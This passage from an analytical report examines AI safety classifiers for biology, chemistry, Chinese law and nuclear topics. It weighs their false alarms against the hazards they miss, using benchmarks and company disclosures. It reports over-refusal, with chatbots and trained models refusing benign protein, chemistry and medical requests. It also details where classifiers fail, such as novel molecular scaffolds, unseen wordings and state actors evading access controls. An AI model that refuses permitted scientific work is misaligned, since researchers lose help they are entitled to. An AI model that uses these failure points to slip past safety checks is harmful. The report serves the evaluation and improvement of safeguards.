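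OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Organisations apply through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, describing themselves and their intended uses, and those that pass can use its mainline models for biology. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI calls its approach to dual-use cases conservative and admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. The programme offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, after a review that includes their biosafety and security controls.

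Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for the life sciences, requires a separate application as well as a subscription. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists two routes, one for organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements and one for academic laboratories at American universities. *Request access* describes the model as a research preview and warns that some applicants will have to wait. The drug company Novo Nordisk is using it to analyse complex datasets and test hypotheses, IT Brief Australia reports. Scientists without an institution have no obvious way into any of these programmes, nor do small laboratories outside the United States that have no agreement with OpenAI.

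Anthropic has published some results from the unlocked models, but they come from its own tests, not from participants. It reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind 12 targets and that outside laboratories found nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a rate it gives as 10–15% for the field. One of the targets was EGFR, the human receptor in RefusalBench's benign sample prompt, so Anthropic advertises its restricted model with a task that Weidener and colleagues chose as an example of harmless work.

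The loss from a fallback looks smaller in a comparison with Opus. On a protein-binder test reported by Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 82.6%. But Opus was tested without safeguards, and ordinary users get it with filters on. On a broader test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. The gap is tiny, but an average over many sciences is weak evidence about biology, for the same reason that a low overall false positive rate is.

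Neither company appears to have published how often the relaxed safeguards still block verified scientists. That rate would show whether verification solves the problem.

### Working scientists in the misuse cases

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a threat assessment of five cases, found between December and August, in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons work. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two cases involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, which enhances a pathogen in the laboratory, usually to study how it might cause a pandemic. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off a group of researchers after their behaviour raised alarms.

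Anthropic linked these cases to significant dual-use research efforts associated with "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". It did not think the cases meant that a biological attack with Claude's help was imminent.

The cases support caution because they show that some professional-looking research requests come from people Anthropic has reason to fear. A classifier that was more lenient with expert-sounding requests would be more lenient with theirs too. But we can't estimate p from five cases without knowing how many harmless researchers asked similar things. The cases also don't show that anyone was building a weapon, and outsiders have only Anthropic's account of them.

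Anthropic concluded that safeguarding such content will require "account and institutional signals" to establish which users are legitimate, along with stored data to identify misuse. This partly agrees with Feldman and colleagues, since the text of a request didn't establish the user's intent. It also exposes a weakness in their proposal, because an institution's word lowers the chance of hazard only if the institution is trustworthy, and a state weapons programme would vouch for its own staff.

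### The dispute over costs

Both sides can accept the cost rule but disagree about its inputs. Those who favour strict blocking argue that M is large. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts mainly feared that AI would help less-skilled actors, and they worried more about pandemics than about chemical attacks. If that ranking is right, a company should set a lower threshold for virology than for chemistry rather than treat every alarming scientific term alike.

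Critics argue that F is larger than it looks. A user who is wrongly blocked loses a few minutes or gets a worse answer, but if a treatment is delayed or never developed as a result, nobody records it. Patrick Boyle's complaint about daily frustration is one of the few first-hand accounts. Anthropic concedes that the blocked subjects are also the ones where dangerous material and medicine are hardest to separate. Making live vaccines requires growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

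They can also argue that r is high. Researchers cited by Bettelheim and Owens say developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments. A strict chatbot doesn't stop anyone from using those models. But a specialised model that designs a sequence doesn't guide a novice through the laboratory work, where a general chatbot might help most.

The critics' case is strongest for everyday medicine, where hazards are very unlikely and Anthropic has since changed its rules. For virology, a cautious threshold seems defensible as long as r is low, but it would be easier to accept if more of the people it blocks could get verified access.

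### Policy, margin or error

The table sorts the main blocks on harmless requests from the earlier tests by the company's stated policy at the time.

| Blocked requests | Stated policy | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions and rare diseases (Fable 5) | Block almost all biology | Policy |
| Properties of biologics (Fable 5) | Block almost all biology | Policy |
| Syntheses of benign molecules (Fable 5) | Unclear for ordinary chemistry | Can't tell |
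| Specialists' questions close to risky subjects (Claude Opus and Sonnet) | Block a narrow class of weapons content | Safety margin |
| Tasks on ordinary human proteins (Claude Opus and Sonnet) | Block a narrow class of weapons content | Error, or a margin Anthropic hadn't announced |
| Defensive questions with dangerous words (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Block a narrow class of weapons content | Mostly error |
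| Commit hashes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Block weapons-related tasks | Error |

The stated policy for the Opus and Sonnet models is the one Anthropic published with Opus 4 in 2025, but the company may have broadened its rules for later versions. If so, some of the refusals on protein tasks would be policy rather than error. Broader rules would not explain Sonnet 4.6's results on the defensive questions, because it refused those more often than the hazardous ones, which a safety margin should never cause.

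The first row implies that if all of the medical questions counted as biology, the launch classifier was right to refuse them, and its errors on that test were the questions that Fable 5 answered. Few doctors would describe the result that way, so it makes sense to check what a classifier was meant to block before blaming its training.

The update gives a rough estimate of how many of Fable 5's biology blocks between June and August were deliberate. If the 85% refers to all biology fallbacks, most of them disappeared once Anthropic chose to stop blocking everyday questions, and many of the rest were on subjects it still blocks on purpose. Some of the blocks may have been misfires even under the launch rules, but on this reading most were deliberate. No comparable figure exists for the Opus and Sonnet models.

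OpenAI's deliberate blocks are harder to distinguish from its errors. OpenAI has admitted that friction is high, which suggests that it intended some of GPT-5.5's refusals on human proteins. But GPT-5.5 also refused requests for analysis scripts far more often than requests for structure prediction. Caution about dangerous biology doesn't explain why scripts would be riskier, so at least part of that gap is probably error.

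## Do classifiers adapted to a field block less without missing hazards?

The obvious remedy for mistaken blocks is a domain-adapted classifier, which a developer trains on or equips with data from one specialist field. Developers have reported on at least five such systems since 2025, covering chemistry, law, nuclear technology and biology. Only one report clearly shows both false alarms and missed hazards falling on the same test, which covers Chinese law.

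### Judging the molecule and the request separately

*ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed case. It describes a system designed for language models connected to chemistry software or laboratory equipment, where a bad answer could be carried out as an experiment. One part classifies the molecule, another assesses what the user wants to do with it, and a fixed rule combines the results.

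The molecular part looks up the compound in a registry, which in the main test was a partial list of substances controlled under US federal law. It also calculates four scores. One measures how closely the compound's structure resembles that of known controlled substances, and another compares basic properties such as molecular weight. The other two predict how strongly the compound acts on 12 targets in the human body, including the opioid receptors.

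The four scores have different scales, so Shao and colleagues convert each one to a probability by comparing it with the scores of n background compounds:

p = (1 + number of background compounds that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

They then add up −log p for the four scores. In the main test, n was 399. If three background compounds match or beat a new compound on structural similarity, then p = 4/400 = 0.01, which contributes 4.6 to the total. If the other three probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, they contribute 2.3, 1.6 and 0.7, and the total is 9.2. The threshold was about 8.25, so the method would flag this compound even though only one of its scores is extreme. Of 401 further background compounds, 20 exceeded the threshold, in line with the false-alarm rate of about 5% that the team had chosen in advance.

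The request classifier is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 874 examples to sort requests into four classes. Descriptive requests ask for information about a compound, protective requests ask how to stay safe around it, transformative requests ask how to make or convert it, and acquisition requests ask how to get it. The last two classes count as operational. The classifier reads every request in two phrasings, and the rule works roughly as follows.

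| Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The input is invalid, or two labels tie | Hold for review |
| Both phrasings are descriptive or protective | Allow, even if the compound has a flag |
| At least one phrasing is operational, and the compound has a flag | Block |
| No flag, but the labels conflict or the evidence on the compound is incomplete | Hold for review |
| No flag, complete evidence, both phrasings operational | Allow |

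The second row matters most for false alarms. A toxicologist can name a dangerous substance in every sentence and still get an answer, provided the classifier identifies the request as descriptive or protective. However, the rule treats every description of a compound as safe, so a company that deliberately blocks some explanations, as Anthropic does in virology, would need a stricter rule.

### How much the compound sways the decision

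Shao and colleagues also tested whether compounds act as trigger words. They recorded the classifier's label for each of 32 requests with the compound left out, then inserted each of 104 compounds into each request, making 3,328 combinations. The label changed in 379 combinations (11.39%) for the unadapted Qwen model and in 2 (0.06%) for a fine-tuned version.

The published totals also show that every one of these changes turned a correct label into a wrong one. Without a compound, each model mislabelled one of the 32 requests. That request accounts for 104 errors, one per compound. With compounds inserted, the unadapted model made 483 errors, which is 104 plus its 379 changed labels. The fine-tuned model made 106 errors, which is 104 plus its 2 changed labels.

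This is good evidence that a compound's identity alone can mislead a small language model, and that a few hundred training examples can remove most of the problem. The team describes no change to the tokenizer, so the improvement didn't require the extended chemical vocabularies discussed earlier. The test doesn't show, though, how many of the 379 changes made a harmless request look operational and how many did the reverse, and the unadapted model was a general language model that nobody had trained as a guard.

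This test used an intermediate version of the fine-tuned model, and the final version was less consistent than the 0.06% result suggests. One request in the main test asked for an explanation of the fields in an existing approval form for obtaining a sample. In one phrasing of this request, the final classifier labelled it correctly for 259 compounds and failed for 233, although only the compound changed. The compound could still change the decision when the wording was close to the classifier's decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with "meth", which had a large effect only in prompts that the model already tended to refuse.

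### What the combined system stopped

For the main test, Shao and colleagues used 82 "risk" compounds that the US government placed under control after 2016, and 410 reference compounds from a public database of bioactive molecules. They put each compound into 64 requests, half of them operational.

| Requests | Number | Blocked | Held for review | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational, risk compounds | 2,624 | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0% |
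| Operational, reference compounds | 13,120 | 4.1% | 21.0% | 74.9% |
| Descriptive, all compounds | 7,872 | 0.6% | 2.8% | 96.6% |
| Protective, all compounds | 7,872 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A request waiting for review has not been answered, so it makes sense to count it as blocked. Counted this way, the system blocked every operational request about a risk compound, 1.7% of the descriptive and protective requests, and 25.1% of the operational requests about reference compounds. Youden's J is therefore 0.98 if the harmless requests are the descriptive and protective ones, and 0.75 if they are the operational ones about reference compounds. A chemist who makes compounds for a living would be blocked more often than a safety officer.

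Most of that 25.1% comes from incomplete records. The molecular scores flagged 17 of the 410 reference compounds, about as many as expected from the 5% allowance. Another 86 needed checks on their identity or sources, so the system held every operational request about them. Better records would let the system release those requests, but a better language model wouldn't help. A drug company might fare worse, because many of its compounds are in no public record.

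All 32 operational requests about a given risk compound had the same outcome, so the 93.9% block rate is effectively based on 82 compounds rather than 2,624 independent requests. The system blocked requests about 77 of those compounds, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

The registry also made the task easier because its contents date from September 2026, after most or all of the risk compounds had come under control. It helped to flag 59 of the 82. The molecular scores, which used models and reference substances from before 2016, flagged 52 (63%), including compounds that the registry also flagged. The 63% figure is the better guide for a substance that no authority has listed yet.

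### Paperwork and unfamiliar structures

All 269 descriptive requests that the system stopped came from two templates. It stopped the question about the approval form for 233 of the 492 compounds, and for 36 it stopped a request to edit a factual summary of the compound for clarity. Both templates contain words associated with obtaining or changing something, but neither asks for help with a substance. The same fault affects programmers who ask whether to ignore a warning.

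Shao and colleagues propose training on more administrative and editorial examples, much as Dixon and colleagues added harmless sentences with identity terms. Until someone does that, the rate could average 1.7% and still be very high for some users, such as staff in a company's regulatory department, who deal with approval forms all day.

Missed hazards were also concentrated among substances with an unfamiliar scaffold, the framework of rings at a molecule's core. In a separate experiment, the team tested the system on 107 past US government decisions to control a substance, giving the molecular part only the controlled substances listed before each date. Using structural similarity and basic properties, the system flagged 57 of the 58 substances with a familiar scaffold but only 33 of the 49 with a new one. When the team added predictions of activity in the body, it flagged 57 and 32,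 respectively. The added predictions caught one substance the system had missed, but it lost two others because the threshold had to rise to keep false alarms at about 5%.

This is domain shift in molecules instead of text. The system scores a compound by its resemblance to known examples, so it does worst on the compounds that resemble them least. Another 25 substances had too few earlier examples to calculate a score. If those count as misses, the share detected falls from 84% to 68%.

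Shao and colleagues wrote and labelled the test requests themselves. They had also examined the requests' wording during development, although no test request was identical to a training example. They checked that the system withheld blocked requests from simulated tools, but haven't yet tried it with live ones. Medicines and new psychoactive drugs make up 88.5% of their chemical collection, so the results may not apply to pesticides or industrial chemicals.

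### General guard models and chatbots on chemistry

The same team tested three general guard models on operational requests about 13 risk compounds and 13 control compounds with similar properties. Each compound appeared in 16 variants of the request, chosen to strain the classifiers, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

| Guard model | Control requests blocked | Risk requests blocked | J |
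|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 34.1% | 26.0% | −0.08 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 7.2% | 9.1% | 0.02 |
| Nemotron Content Safety | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.00 |

None of the three classifiers could distinguish the harmless requests from the hazardous ones. Llama Guard blocked more harmless requests than hazardous ones, but with 13 compounds in each group, that difference could easily be chance. It also had no instructions about chemistry and applied only its general rules. GPT-OSS Safeguard had a written chemistry policy and hardly did better, so missing instructions can't be the whole explanation.

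Llama Guard's 34.1% and ChemGuard-MS's 1.7% can't be read as a before and after. The 34.1% is for operational requests, where ChemGuard-MS's figure is 25.1%, and the two systems were not evaluated on the same test. Shao and colleagues don't make the comparison either.

They did measure how often chatbots refuse harmless requests of this kind. In June 2026, they asked 22 chatbots for help with making, preparing or obtaining 200 compounds that had been inactive in every laboratory toxicity test on record. The chatbots explicitly refused 6.1% of these requests on average, compared with 22.1% of requests about 100 risk compounds. GPT-5.4 mini refused 54% of the harmless requests and GPT-5.5 refused 10.5%, while the three Claude models refused none. Yet in RefusalBench, GPT-5.4 mini refused only 4.3% of the benign protein prompts, and the Claude models tested there refused about a third or more.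 A chatbot that rarely refuses harmless requests from biologists may therefore refuse many from chemists, and vice versa.

Half of the 200 compounds structurally resembled a risk compound. The chatbots refused 5.4% of requests about those and 6.8% of requests about the others, so the resemblance doesn't seem to have caused the false alarms.

### A chemistry model that became too cautious

*SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind onepot-Bench 0, separates the molecule from the request inside the main model. It uses chemistry models that can read a molecule as text or as a graph, a map of its atoms and bonds. During training, the team attached two small classifiers, one to learn to recognise hazardous molecules and the other to recognise requests for a laboratory procedure.

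Their test set has 100 harmful requests for procedures, 100 permitted questions about hazardous molecules, and 122 ordinary requests for procedures with benign molecules. The table shows the results for Omni-Mol v2, their main starting model.

| | Text only, before | Text only, after | With graph, before | With graph, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests attempted | 50% | 0% | 92% | 2% |
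| Permitted questions about hazardous molecules refused | 2% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Ordinary requests about benign molecules refused | 0% | 15.6% | 0% | 10.7% |

Toxicologists worry most that a model will refuse a question merely because the molecule is dangerous. The trained model doesn't do this, but it now refuses some ordinary chemistry requests it used to answer. On the procedure requests alone, J rose from 0.50 to 0.84 with text and from 0.08 to 0.87 with graphs, so the training did more than make the model stricter across the board. GPT-4o, without this training, refused 14.8% of the same ordinary requests and attempted 64% of the harmful ones.

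The new refusals probably stem from the training data, which contains 1,034 harmful requests for procedures and 984 ordinary ones, with the same instructions in both groups. Using only the instruction, the model would be right about half the time, so it has to recognise the molecule to do better. The benign molecules it refused were only slightly more similar to the hazardous training molecules than the ones it answered (an average of 0.28 versus 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), so it wasn't simply confusing similar molecules.

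In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the model only on examples with graphs. It refused 19.7% of the ordinary requests that came with a graph and 74.6% of those in text alone. A model trained only on text refused no ordinary requests that came with graphs, but it attempted 94% of the harmful ones. A safety rule that a model learns from one representation of a molecule may produce false alarms or misses with another.

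The results also varied with the starting model. In ReactXT, a model specialised for a single chemistry task, the same training raised refusals of ordinary requests from under 1% to 37.7% with text and 35.3% with graphs. For Omni-Mol, replacing the familiar instructions with six new ones raised these refusals to 30.3% with text and 24.6% with graphs. These figures may overstate the failure to generalise, because one of the six instructions is suspicious enough that refusing it would be reasonable even for a benign molecule. If the instructions appeared equally often and the model always refused that one, its refusal rates on the other five would be about 16% and 10%, almost the same as with the familiar instructions.

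### Legal questions with criminal vocabulary

The clearest improvement comes from outside the natural sciences. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) adapted a safety classifier to Chinese questions about law and regulatory compliance. People who ask whether something is a crime have to name the crime, so their questions contain many alarming words.

Chen started with Laya, a model with 322 million parameters that classifies prompts directly instead of writing text. The test set has 238 legitimate questions and 369 violations. Two specialists labelled the prompts independently, and a third settled their disagreements. For comparison, Chen also trained a much simpler classifier that mainly counts words.

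| Classifier | Harmless questions blocked | Violations missed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, unadapted | 35.7% | 15.4% | 0.49 |
| Word-count classifier, trained on legal data | 5.9% | 3.8% | 0.90 |
| Laya, trained on legal data | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.98 |

Adaptation reduced both false blocks and missed hazards, so a change of threshold can't explain the result. The number of harmless questions wrongly blocked fell from 85 to one. A larger model with a different design improved even more, from blocking 90.3% of harmless questions to blocking none in one setting.

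The classifier in the middle row can't parse sentences, yet it achieved most of the gain once it was trained on enough legal text. This supports the view that training data matters more than model sophistication. It may also mean that the test is easy because harmless and harmful questions use different vocabulary. Chen removed exact duplicates between the training and test sets, but lightly edited copies could remain.

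In a keyword test, Chen inserted criminal law terms into neutral questions. False alarms rose by 84.2% for the unadapted model and barely rose for the adapted one. In the reverse test, Chen kept the alarming words and changed the rest of the question. The unadapted model still gave the harmless questions risk scores above 0.88, while the adapted model scored them at 0.003 and attacks at 0.992. These differences are large, but Chen doesn't report how many questions the tests used or whether the 84.2% is in percentage points.

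Specialising the model made it worse at general safety questions overall. It improved on some topics, such as illegal activities, but its accuracy on a Chinese test of 2,100 questions fell from 60.3% to 56.8%. Mixing 458 general examples into the training raised accuracy to 65.1% without harming the results on legal questions, and Chen presents this as a recovery. But 1,406 of the test questions are harmless, so a classifier that allowed everything would score 67%. The published counts give a J of 0.05 for the unadapted model, −0.03 after the legal training and 0.15 after the mixed training. All three are close to useless on general questions, perhaps partly because the test converts multiple-choice items into a yes-or-no verdict. A company that used such a classifier would need another one for its non-legal traffic.

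### A nuclear classifier in real traffic

In 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile. After a year of testing Claude, NNSA staff gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that it can be hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

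Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and the agency couldn't share classified information, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that there were more than 300. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

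Those figures imply that about 81 of the 300 prompts were harmless. All of the errors were misses, which made up 3.8% of the whole test and 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 / 5.2) were harmful. Zero false alarms in 81 harmless prompts is compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 3.6%. The result was encouraging, but it gives only limited support to Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate education, medicine or research.

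The classifier raised false alarms once it ran on a portion of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing them. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. Anthropic does not report the false alarm rate before or after that step. It was using the classifier to monitor for misuse, so a false flag did not necessarily block an answer.

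The synthetic prompts probably contained few conversations like these. Users' interests change with the news, and a fixed test set can't include topics that come up later, even when the agency that knows most about the subject has checked the labels.

### Filtering training data with a list and a classifier

A filter can also screen the text a model learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a small language model's training data to see whether the model would remain ignorant of the subject. Their filter shows what a trained classifier adds to a word list.

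The filter uses a list of specialist terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers on sensitive topics. It passes any document that contains fewer than two of these terms. The strict version deletes all the others. The milder version uses a second classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, to select which of them to delete.

In the last phase of training, which uses more specialist text, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, restoring nearly half of the documents the list had caught. Nobody checked by hand how many of those were harmless, so these aren't false positive rates. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage reduces false positives but misses more hazards.

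Restoring the documents seems to have reduced safety only a little in the finished models. On two tests of knowledge related to biological threats, the model averaged 39.7% without any filter, 29.9% with the list alone, and 30.4% with the classifier added in the last phase. The half-point difference between the two filtered models is small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from a single trained model. Average scores for general knowledge, in the same order, were 56.1%, 55.5% and 57.9%.

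Much of the outcome depends on the threshold. The classifier deleted any document that scored above 0.0105. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 2.02% of documents. If the score were a true probability, the cost rule from the previous section would imply that a miss is about 94 times as bad as a wrongful deletion. Developers of a data filter can be strict because a wrongful deletion removes one document out of millions, and no one is waiting for an answer.

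O'Brien and colleagues also saw a risk of domain shift. Their expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, while the training data included every kind of web page. To prepare the classifier for that variety, they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added about 75,000 ordinary documents labelled by another model.

### Which results would hold up elsewhere

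The five systems measure different things, so the rows below show how each one changed and can't rank them against each other.

| System | Field | False positives, before | False positives, after | Misses, before and after | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemGuard-MS | Chemistry | No figure | 1.7% of descriptive and protective requests, 25.1% of operational ones | No figure; 0% (6.1% held for review) | 492 compounds in the team's own 64 requests |
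| SafeMol, on Omni-Mol v2 | Chemistry | 0% | 15.6% with text, 10.7% with graphs | 50% to 0% with text, 92% to 2% with graphs | 222 requests for procedures |
| COGNIT-Guard | Chinese law | 35.7% | 0.4% | 15.4% to 1.6% | 607 legal and compliance prompts |
| Nuclear classifier | Nuclear weapons | No figure | 0% in testing, some in real traffic | No figure; 5.2% | More than 300 synthetic prompts |
| Deep Ignorance filter | Biology | 9.36% of documents removed (not an error rate) | 4.96% of documents removed | No direct figure; threat knowledge 29.9% to 30.4% | Training documents and knowledge tests |

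The finding most likely to hold up is that training on a field's own text makes a classifier less sensitive to alarming names. Shao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Chen all found this with different models, and their results fit earlier findings on ordinary words by Dixon and colleagues and by Li and Liu. The effect in COGNIT-Guard is large enough that it would probably remain substantial on legal questions from another source, even if the false positive rate there were 3% or 5% instead of 0.4%.

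ChemGuard-MS's perfect record on operational requests is much less reliable. The test included only 32 wordings of such requests, and zero failures in that many is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. Real users would also use wordings that the test did not include. The two-phrasing rule gives some protection, because an operational request is classified as harmless only if the classifier makes the mistake twice.

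SafeMol's low refusal rate on permitted questions might carry over to similar models, but its effect on ordinary chemistry depends on the model. The nuclear classifier's result of zero has already failed to hold. Deep Ignorance has the advantage of measuring its outcome separately from the filter's verdicts, but some of the papers behind its knowledge tests were also among the filter's training examples. This overlap probably made the filter look better on those tests than it would on other hazardous knowledge.

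None of the five reports gives a false positive rate for working scientists in live use. Anthropic's rewritten biology classifier comes closest, with its 85% drop, but Anthropic hasn't published how the number of missed hazards changed. For chemistry, the best available estimate is therefore a range. An adapted classifier might stop very few questions about a dangerous compound and still stop a quarter of the requests to make a harmless one.
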